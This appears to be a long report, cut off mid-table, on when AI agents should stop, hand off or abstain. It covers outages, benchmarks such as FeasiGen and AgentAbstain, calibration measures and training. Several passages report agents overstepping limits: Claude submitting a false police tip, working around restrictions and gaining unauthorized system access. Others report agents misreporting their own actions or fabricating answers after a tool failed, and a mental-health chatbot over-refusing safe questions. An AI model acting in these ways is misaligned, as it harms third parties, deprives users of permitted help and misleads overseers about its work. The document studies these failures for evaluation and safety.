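A low limit on retries makes sense because each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent and the next retry will fail too. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary, a retry gets past a temporary fault half the time, and no retry gets past a permanent one. The first retry then has a 40% chance of working. If the retries keep failing, the chance falls to 33% for the second, 25% for the third, 17% for the fourth and 10% for the fifth.

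A circuit breaker is software that monitors calls to another service across many requests and, once too many fail, blocks all further calls for a set time. Callers get an immediate error, and the failing service has time to recover. The breaker then lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the breaker blocks calls again. The breaker needs the trial call to detect that the service has recovered, whereas ambulance crews who stop resuscitation have no comparable way to discover a mistake.

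A program can recognize some permanent errors without counting failed attempts. A malformed request will fail every time, so Google advises programs never to retry it. Google also advises services to label their errors so that callers can tell permanent ones from temporary ones.

None of these rules repairs anything, so if the fault persists, somebody has to find it. Many teams keep runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known kinds of failure. A useful runbook also includes conditions for stopping and calling the engineer on duty, such as two failed restarts, ten minutes without recovery, or a next step that could delete data. It is better to set these conditions in advance, because during an incident one more restart always seems easy to try. The software can still make that restart after the call, while the engineer is logging in.

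### An outage that automation could not repair

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage of DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB's network address.

Amazon manages those addresses automatically. One program writes plans listing the addresses to use, and three independent copies of a second program apply them. That night, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a newer plan was in place, and it overwrote that plan with its old one. Another copy was clearing out old plans and deleted this one, which removed every address for the service. The deletion also prevented all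 three copies from applying new plans, so having spares did not help.

Engineers identified the problem within an hour and had restored the addresses by 2:25 AM. Then a second system failed, the one that manages the physical servers on which customers rent virtual machines. During the outage it had lost its temporary claims on many of those servers. It tried to renew the claims, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure. After trying several remedies, they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 AM the system had all its claims back.

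Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service. New machines were starting before their network settings arrived, so they failed one check and passed the next. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back. The automation had been making things worse, and stopping it was the most useful response available.

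The outage also blocked a route to human help, because customers could not open support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned. Its designers had prepared for the account system failing to respond, but not for it returning wrong information, which locked out legitimate users. An agent's way of reaching a person should not depend on the systems it is trying to repair.

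Amazon's summary is about conventional automation. An AI agent might have noticed the missing addresses sooner, but it would also have had no procedure to follow for the second failure. An agent that checks whether a step is safe only at the start of a long job could fail in the same way, so it needs to check again just before taking the step.

### Taking away a tool the agent needs

Outages are a poor way to measure how often agents carry on when they should stop, because nobody knows beforehand what will work. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* avoids this problem with FeasiGen, a method that builds infeasible tasks by removing tools.

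FeasiGen first identifies which tools a task needs. Three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, attempt the same task with the same fixed set of tools. Suppose all three succeed in booking a flight. One uses the flight search, the calendar and the payment tool, another uses the search and the payment tool, and the third uses the search, a weather service and the payment tool. All three used the search and the payment tool, so FeasiGen removes both. The calendar and the weather service remain, but they cannot book a flight.

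FeasiGen produced 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible from 2,327 tasks in four public test sets. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% could not be done. In most of the 15 exceptions, either another tool could do the job or the user's request already contained the missing information. In one case, FeasiGen removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. An agent that kept working on one of these 15 tasks may have been right to do so.

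The researchers then tested nine models and measured the false continue rate, which is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent carries on instead of stopping. It ranged from 23.5% to 73.9%. Five of the nine show the pattern (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes):

| Model | Original tasks completed | False continue rate | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on |
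|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The two models that stopped most reliably also completed the fewest of the original tasks. They may simply have been more inclined to stop, including on tasks they could have finished. The paper gives no separate rate for needless stops, so this remains a guess.

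Agents had the most trouble with customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried on with 99.1% of the infeasible ones. The researchers suggest that these tasks involve longer chains of steps, which make it harder to see that a missing tool matters.

All this happened even though the instructions told every model to judge first whether the task was feasible. If a tool was missing, the model was to reply only with the word STOP and the reason, without trying a workaround or answering from its own knowledge. Few ordinary users write such instructions, so agents could well carry on more often in daily use. However, the test treats answering from memory as an error even when a user would usually be glad of the answer, such as when asking for the meaning of a word.

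Larger models were not reliably better. The false continue rate fell with size in the Qwen3.5 family, but it rose between the two largest Llama 3.1 models. Letting models reason at length before answering cut the rate by about 15 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. That model tended to suggest outside services the user could try. These suggestions may help, provided the model also makes clear that it has not done the job.

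Models used between 2.3 and 5.0 times as many tokens when they carried on as when they stopped. The comparison is rough because they carried on with different tasks from the ones they stopped on, and those tasks may have been longer anyway. The extra use is also small. Over 1,000 infeasible tasks, GPT-5.5 would carry on with 235 and use about 1.1 million extra tokens. But no test run lasted more than ten turns, whereas a real agent may work for hours, and someone waiting for a repair loses those hours too.

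### Letting one model plan and another act

Some agents divide the work between a planner, which breaks the task into steps and lists what each step requires, and an executor, which carries out the steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's false continue rate was 54.6% when it worked alone and 17.5% when GPT-5.5 planned for it. The rate probably fell because a planner has to name the tools before the executor uses them, so a missing tool is obvious immediately.

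The paper's introduction presents this as a fall in the average, but both figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Much of the gain may also come from giving the decision to a better judge. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of 23.5%, so dividing the work may have contributed only the last 6 percentage points.

Splitting planning from execution worked better with other pairs of models. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of infeasible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B with 24.3%. When Qwen3.5-122B planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 2.6%.

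The researchers tested the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped every task would have scored a perfect 0%. The paper also gives each pair a combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks, but for the feasible ones it uses the results the executor got working alone, which assumes that the planner never stops a task needlessly. Before adopting such a pair, a company should also run it on the original tasks and count how many it abandons.

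### AI agents in live incidents

Companies already use AI agents to respond when their own systems fail. The largest figure comes from Microsoft, which reported in April 2026 that its Azure SRE Agent had autonomously handled more than 35,000 incidents in nine months. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) For one product, containing a problem took three minutes with the agent, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for people alone.

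FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026) points out that Microsoft never defined "autonomously handled". A month earlier, the company had described the same number of incidents as "mitigated". An incident that the agent investigated and then passed to an engineer might fit one description but not the other. Microsoft also did not explain whether the three minutes and the 40.5 hours refer to similar incidents.

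*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's coding tool Kiro. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when replies from an AI model were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had written a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem and recommended what to do next. The engineer on duty read it and made the decision. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information.

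Microsoft restricts another of its systems in a similar way. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that investigates database failures using a map of problems and checks drawn from over 1,300 past incidents. Its database queries can read data but not change it. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Salter (2026) reports that Beth Adele Long, a consultant on incident response, recommends read-only access because any power to make changes that is great enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. A read-only agent can still mislead an engineer, but a wasted search doesn't change the system.

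Other companies let agents make repairs. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent found and fixed every fault in SREGym, a benchmark based on real incidents. They add that, until the past year, agents declared too quickly that they had found the answer, and attempted large code changes when undoing a recent update would have been enough. The new result is a big improvement at repair, but a benchmark on which an agent can fix everything doesn't test whether it leaves alone the faults it should. At AngelList, a customer, the same agent handled half of the incidents from start to finish, so its behavior in the other half matters a good deal.

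Knowing when to stop also requires knowing what caused the fault. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still struggles to tell a cause from something that happened at the same time. An agent that misidentifies the cause may work on the wrong part of the system and wrongly conclude that it has run out of options.

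Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers learn how a system fails by dealing with routine incidents. If agents take those over, people will get only the hardest cases and will have had less practice, so q2, the recipient's chance of success after a hand-off, will fall over time. A company that relies on handing hard cases to people therefore has to keep them in practice, perhaps by leaving them some incidents that the agent could have solved.

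### When the agent is blocked

An agent may also run into a deliberate restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. Anthropic says most were forms of what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Training can encourage this if it rewards only finished tasks.

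The best-known case is slightly different. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them, although it had none. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

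Claude was able to complete that form, but it needed to recognize that it should not do every task it can. Anthropic judged the cases' real-world impact to be minimal and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Sometimes an agent has false information about where it is working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the internet. Good judgment about permission can fail when it rests on wrong facts, so developers also need to set limits outside the model.

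### What a hand-off report should contain

An agent that stops without explaining itself leaves the next person to start again, and perhaps to repeat a step that did damage. Suppose an agent is looking after a nightly job that charges 9,000 customers' cards, and the job fails partway through. The agent restarts it once from the point where it stopped, it fails again, and the agent calls an engineer. Its report should cover four things:

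| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent tried | Restarted the job once at 02:14, from customer 4,113. It failed after two minutes with the same error from the card company. |
| What changed | The job has now charged 4,350 customers. The agent has paused it and changed no settings. |
| What is unknown | Whether 38 payments in progress at the second failure went through. The card company has not confirmed them. |
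| What nobody should repeat | Do not run the job from the beginning, because it would charge thousands of people twice. |

The last row may be the most valuable. An engineer who has just woken up will be tempted to rerun the job, and here that would be worse than leaving it alone until morning.

The report should also separate what the agent observed from what it concluded. If the card company returned an error, the agent should report the error and label any claim that the company is down as a guess, since a wrong guess might send the engineer to the wrong place. If the agent has ruled out an explanation, it should give its evidence so that the engineer can reconsider the explanation if the evidence is weak. The agent should also say why it stopped, because a missing permission and a used-up budget may need different people to fix them.

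All of this should fit on one screen, with the decision the engineer has to make at the top. Somarouthu's engineer could reply in one sentence because the agent had reduced the problem to a choice between two actions.

After sending the report, the agent should ask the engineer to confirm that she has taken over, and keep watching the job without restarting it until she does. If she doesn't answer within five minutes, the agent should call the next person on the list.

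## How can an assistant's judgment that it cannot help be tested?

To check whether an assistant was right to stop, a tester would have to see how the same case turns out both when it stops and when it continues, but only one of these ever happens. A bad outcome after the assistant stops proves little, because the case may have been hopeless or the outcome may have been bad only because the assistant stopped.

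### Three substitutes for the missing outcome

Testers can build cases in which the right answer is seldom in dispute. If they ask an agent to recover a record that never existed, they know that q1 is zero. FeasiGen does much the same by removing tools. With software, testers can also save a system's state and run it twice from that point, with the agent stopping in one run and continuing in the other. But these cases are only as realistic as testers make them, and nobody can construct a case about a person in crisis where the right answer is known.

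For conversations, experts can instead list what a good reply contains and score the assistant against that list, as clinicians did for DistressBench. The score measures how closely a reply matches professional opinion, which can be wrong, as it was about giving oxygen for heart attacks.

A randomized trial with real outcomes comes closest to showing what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently. After a user refuses a referral, a company could have its chatbot repeat the referral to a random half of users and ask the other half what is stopping them, then find out how many in each group reached help. Both replies are defensible, so neither group would get worse care than it does now. If 10% of one group and 12% of the other reached help, the trial would need about 3,800 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

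Deaths are rarer, so a trial that measures them needs more people. At Robert Litman's estimated suicide rate for people at high risk, a two-year trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to show that a chatbot prevented one death in five. The company would probably have replaced the chatbot before the results came in. Even a successful trial measures only an average effect, so it can't show whether the assistant was right not to intervene with a particular user.

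### Why a test needs both kinds of case

Chen and colleagues pair each solvable task with impossible versions of it. If a pair counts only when the agent gets both tasks right, an agent gains nothing by always stopping or never stopping:

| Agent's habit | Impossible tasks only | Feasible tasks only | Both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Never stops | 0% | up to 100% | 0% |
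| Stops at random half the time | 50% | up to 50% | up to 25% |

The feasible and impossible versions of a task should be nearly identical. If the impossible tasks were all longer than the feasible ones, an agent could score well by stopping whenever a task was long.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, show why a test should include safe questions as well as risky ones. They asked Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and three GPT-5 models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had already rated how risky each question was to answer. Ash directly answered the riskiest questions, which asked about methods, only 0.2% of the time, so it would score almost perfectly on a test of those questions alone. But it also directly answered the safest questions, such as which American state has the highest suicide rate, only 5% of the time. The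 GPT models always answered those directly. In the next-safest group, which includes a question about how to help a friend who may be suicidal, Ash answered directly 27% of the time. An indirect answer can still be useful, but Ash was often cautious where there was no danger.

### From unanswerable questions to impossible tasks

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. A typical question is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing. The researchers tested 20 models of the GPT-4o generation, all long since superseded. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones, and some models almost never abstained on a set of medical questions.

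Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and they often gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to tell the user.

AbstentionBench's main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Recall does not penalize abstaining on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked for this needless abstention and found little of it, so relying on recall was reasonable for the models they tested. But a developer could raise a new model's recall by training it to decline everything.

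Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has more recent results on factual questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most correctly, at 79%. The site also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B came third, at 8%, but it is a tiny model that almost certainly knows few of the answers and declines most questions. The site therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. A model that always refused would score zero, better than one that was wrong more often than right.

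*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. The benchmark has no separate class for questions that have an answer the model cannot work out, which are the ones an assistant should hand off. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) directly tests the decision to hand off. Before attempting each of 490 maths problems, models had to decide whether to solve it or delegate it. They took on more problems than they went on to solve, and some delegated almost nothing.

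Models that give instructions to robots also often fail to decline when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested for this, and the best model declined only 39% of the time. More reasoning effort lowered the rate in the GPT-5.4 family.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to AbstentionBench for software agents, tested 17 models on a set of 263 paired tasks. In one task, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

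| | Should act: correct | Should stop: correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are effectively tied, but a test of only one side would have put one or the other well ahead, depending on the side. Both companies have since released newer models. Among the 17 models, those that solved more tasks weren't meaningfully better at stopping.

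Agents did best when a tool was missing, getting both versions right in 67% of pairs, and worst when two sources conflicted, at 28%. This is mildly encouraging, because a missing tool is the case closest to being unable to help. But the benchmark counts a clarifying question as stopping, so its scores don't distinguish an agent that judges a task impossible from one that needs more information.

Liu and colleagues checked the log of each agent's actions as well as its final message. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it took the forbidden step and then told the user it had declined. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent held back without telling the user.

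### Four ways to score a probability

A decision to stop doesn't show how sure the agent was. If the agent also states a probability, testers can score that too. Suppose it has ten broken jobs and estimates the chance that one more attempt will fix each one. The attempts fix four of the five jobs it gave a 90% chance and one of the five it gave a 30% chance.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
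| Brier score | Average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for fixed, 0 for not fixed) | (4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.17 |
| Expected calibration error | Group similar probabilities, find the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps by group size | 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.10 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random fixed job had a higher probability than a random unfixed one, counting ties as half | 16 of 25 pairs right and 8 tied, so 20/25 = 0.80 |
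| Risk-coverage curve | Error rate among the jobs the agent takes on, plotted against the share it takes on, most promising first | 20% errors at 50% coverage, 50% errors at 100% coverage |

A Brier score or calibration error of zero is perfect. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the radiotherapy example. The risk-coverage curve is the most practical of the four for an operator because it shows how many jobs to give the agent if, say, one failure in five is tolerable.

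No single measure is enough. An agent that estimated a 50% chance of success for each of the ten jobs would have a calibration error of zero, because the attempts fixed half of them. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so its estimates would be no use for deciding which jobs to drop.

All four measures compare a forecast with an outcome that somebody observed, so for patients and suicidal users, testers still need a comparison group.

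### How an average hides the crises

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are crises. In the ordinary ones it judges its chance of helping perfectly. In the crises it puts the chance at 5% when the truth is 40%. Its expected calibration error is:

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035

The assistant is very well calibrated by that figure. But if it declines to intervene whenever it puts the chance of helping below 10%, it will decline in all 100 crises, and about 40 people will go without help that would have worked.

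Errors can also cancel. Suppose the assistant also said 5% in 3,500 of the ordinary conversations, where the true success rate was 4%. It would then have predicted 180 successes across the 3,600 conversations where it said 5%. The actual total would also be 180, with 140 successes in the ordinary conversations and 40 in the crises, so the calibration error would be zero.

Testers should therefore report the error on crises separately (here it is 0.35). They also need enough crises, because with only 100, the measured success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Most tests get enough by including crises far more often than they occur in real conversations, so their overall scores don't describe ordinary use.

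### Does an agent know when it is going to fail?

An agent deciding whether to give up needs a forecast partway through the job. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) specifies that this forecast should be about whether the current attempt will eventually reach its goal, not whether the latest step was correct.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and used a second copy of each model to estimate the chance of success. Reviewing the finished work, the copies were far too optimistic:

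| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A simple statistical correction cut the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction lowers the forecasts without changing their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. The corrected forecasts accurately reflected the model's overall success rate but still barely distinguished good work from bad.

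Claude's forecasts partway through a task could be too pessimistic. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. An operator who stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have ended some attempts that were going to succeed.

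Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found much the same on long research tasks. Once an agent had finished, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no signal they tested averaged above 0.60. They tested only open-weight models, because some of their measures need data that companies don't release for closed models.

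The likely reason is that agents often change direction. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. On the fifth step it opened a page about the right man, and two steps later it was 95% confident. A rule that stops agents when their confidence is falling would have stopped this one just before it succeeded.

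Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. This suits a web search, which changes nothing, but is much less suitable for a database repair, because finishing a bad repair can destroy data.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, and that poor decisions came from overestimates. But Chen and colleagues found that two versions of an agent with equally accurate beliefs behaved very differently. A test should therefore record both what the agent believes and what it does.

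### When clinicians disagree

Tests of conversations usually rely on an AI judge, because clinicians can't read every reply from every new model. The best-studied judge for suicide risk belongs to VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the 15 clinicians in a first trial agreed relatively little with one another, and that the judge was more lenient than they were.

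*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports another attempt, after revisions, using 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits the improvement partly to narrower questions and a flow chart for answering them.

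These are good figures, but clinicians still disagreed a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This can happen because the worst single item determines the rating, so two clinicians who differ on one item can give opposite ratings. They disagreed 34% of the time on guiding users to human care, the point that matters most for a hand-off.

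All six raters worked for Spring Health and trained together, so agreement among outside clinicians might be lower. All the researchers worked there too and held shares in the company.

Judd and colleagues re-analysed ratings from an earlier study and found that clinicians agreed most on whether a reply named a specific resource (0.82) and least on whether it directly recognized the risk (0.64). Spotting a phone number is easier than judging whether a reply shows understanding, so a rubric designed for high agreement may come to favour checks for resources over checks for understanding.

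The AI judges missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. Judges can also exaggerate a rare problem. AbstentionBench's judge was 88% accurate on a sample that people had checked. Suppose a judge that accurate, on good and bad replies alike, marks a chatbot that mishandles 5% of crises. It will flag:

0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 15.8%

That is three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies would be fine. Clinicians should re-read a sample of the replies the judge passes as well as those it flags. Bentley and colleagues also advise against letting a model judge itself, and suggest pooling the verdicts of several judges.

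The simulated users were less convincing than the ratings. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 3 out of 5. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. The benchmark may therefore contain fewer of the guarded, indirect users whom chatbots are most likely to miss.

### What 20,000 real conversations add

Stamatis and colleagues also audited real use of Ash in January 2026. Four of the paper's six authors worked for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. They sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had consented, half from September 2025 and half from December. An AI judge flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier, which shows users a banner with crisis resources, had already caught 456 of those, and psychologists reviewed the rest. They confirmed a risk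 in 80, and in 77 of these Ash had given crisis resources in its own reply. The three misses all involved self-harm rather than suicide.

Three misses can look very different depending on what they are divided by:

| Compared with | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 that the AI judge flagged | 0.38% |
| The 80 confirmed risks that the classifier had missed | 3.75% |

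The first figure mostly reflects how rarely the subject came up. The last figure measures how well Ash's replies worked as a backup when the classifier failed.

All three rates are likely too low, because no clinician read the conversations that the judge filtered out. In September, psychologists saw a conversation if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs, but the researchers raised that threshold to three for December. All three misses came from September, so the higher threshold may partly explain why none were found in December. The audit did not measure how often Ash gave crisis resources to people who didn't need them.

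Stamatis and colleagues contrast these results with test failure rates for suicide and self-harm of 0.4% to 11.3%, and conclude that simulated tests may misjudge real performance. Their comparison is weak evidence for this conclusion, though they may be right. The tests ran Ash's model without its safety classifier and counted harmful or direct answers, while the audit covered the whole product and counted missing crisis resources. The 11.3% is the share of the 30 suicide questions that Ash answered directly, harmless ones included. A fair comparison would run the same product in both settings, count the same failure, and include several products to see whether the tests rank them correctly.

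The audit is better evidence of what simulations leave out. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the risk, but Ash's model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

Like DistressBench, the audit measured whether users received resources, not whether they were safer afterwards. In one of the three misses, Ash calmed a user who wanted to cut themselves, but it didn't give them a crisis number. The user later commented that the urge had gone away.

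## How can an assistant be trained to stop at the right time?

Most training gives an assistant no reason to stop. If a finished task earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p points on average, while stopping earns 0. On average, then, trying never scores worse than stopping, even when p is one in a million.

### Making failure cost something

The obvious remedy is to deduct c points for a failure. Trying then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is better than stopping when:

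p > c/(1 + c)

If a successful attempt earns 1 point and stopping earns 0, a 1-point penalty for failure makes an attempt worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%. A 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%, and a 9-point penalty raises it to 90%.

C. K. Chow derived this rule decades before language models, for machines that read printed characters. Chow showed that a machine should reject a character, leaving it for a person to read, when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. With a penalty of 3, an agent scores 1 point less by stopping than by succeeding, and 4 points less by failing. It should therefore stop when its chance of failure is above 1/4, which means its chance of success is below the same 75% threshold.

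Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They show that under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" is never the best answer, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used that kind of grading. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). Because the instructions state the threshold, one model can learn to abstain more often when the threshold is higher.

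Models already have a rough confidence threshold below which they stop. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* puts it at 38.6% for Google's Gemma 27B when the model had no instructions about when to stop. A model would behave that way if it lost about 0.6 points for a wrong answer. The paper also reports that Gemma responded to thresholds in its instructions, though its own confidence carried only about two-thirds as much weight as the threshold.

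A penalty for failure is seriously flawed when people are in danger, because p is the chance of a good outcome, not how much intervening improves that chance. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovery whether or not the assistant intervenes. With a penalty of 3, intervening earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points and stopping earns 0, so training would encourage a needless intervention. If intervening would instead raise the patient's chance from 2% to 40%, it would earn 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 points, so training would teach the assistant to stop when it could help a great deal.

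A developer can avoid both mistakes by rewarding a good outcome whether or not the assistant acts, and subtracting a fixed penalty for acting. Acting then raises the expected reward only when q1 − q0 is larger than the penalty. However, q0 is hard to measure. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) does something similar for tools by including attempts made without them, which helps the training distinguish necessary tool use from needless use. Its method cut tool use by an average of 20% in small models, while their performance rose by about 10%.

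### Learning to defer

Training can also reward an agent for stopping. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model halt at any point in its answer, which triggers a refusal or a hand-off and earns a fixed reward. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and halting earns 0.3, the model should continue only while its chance of success is above 30%. But using a fixed reward means assuming that the refusal or hand-off is equally good in every case.

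Learning to defer drops that assumption by also estimating how likely the recipient is to succeed. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of fixing a billing fault and the engineer on duty has a 90% chance. For a network fault, the agent has a 30% chance and the engineer has a 10% chance. If the agent kept only the faults it had a better than even chance of fixing, it would keep the billing fault and hand over the network fault, when it should do the reverse.

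In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), agents can send a problem to human experts. Working alone, the experts correctly answered 97.5% of competition maths problems and 88% of questions from a broad academic test. Even good experts' accuracy varies by subject, so an agent that learned a single average accuracy for all humans would sometimes defer to the wrong person.

### What training for persistence produces

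Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained two versions of a small model to use tools, one by example and the other by reward. They gave both versions tasks in which a vital tool had failed and there was no alternative. The version trained by example tended to treat the error message as a normal result. The version trained by reward usually noticed the failure, and might even write that the tool seemed unavailable, but then made up an answer anyway. Its training had contained only solvable tasks, so it had never been rewarded for stopping.

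*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that could refuse a query instead of returning irrelevant passages. For three agents, the refusals raised the share of questions declined from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1, an agent whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", declined less than 1% of the time. Its reward may not fully explain this, since the refusals also had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

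In August 2026, OpenAI reported that tasks no model had solved made up 22% of one test set but 93% of the tasks linked to misconduct by persistent agents. Teaching agents to stop honestly may therefore make them safer as well as cheaper to run.

### Knowing, acting and holding

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether an agent could learn to stop without changing its weights. They distinguish between knowing whether a task is feasible, acting on that knowledge, and sticking to a sound judgment when someone questions it.

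The researchers' agent used GPT-5.5 and worked in two settings, a computer's command line and customer service for a simulated shop. Some blocked tasks lacked something essential, and others had conflicting requirements. A third kind, which they call traps, looked normal until the agent had started work. In the shop, for instance, the agent might look up an order and find that it belonged to somebody else.

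On 64 blocked command-line tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 but responded correctly in only 26 of those. In the other 28, it invented a result, failed to formally abandon the task, or gave the wrong reason.

An automated search then rewrote the harness over eight rounds, trying three versions in each and keeping the best. When it selected for correct stopping alone, the rate on the command-line tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. (The starting figure is higher than 26 in 64 because it comes from a separate run.) But these were the tasks on which the search had chosen the harness. Retail tasks that it had not used gave a very different result:

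| Harness selected for | Tasks | Blocked tasks: correct stops | Feasible tasks: successes |
|---|---|---|---|
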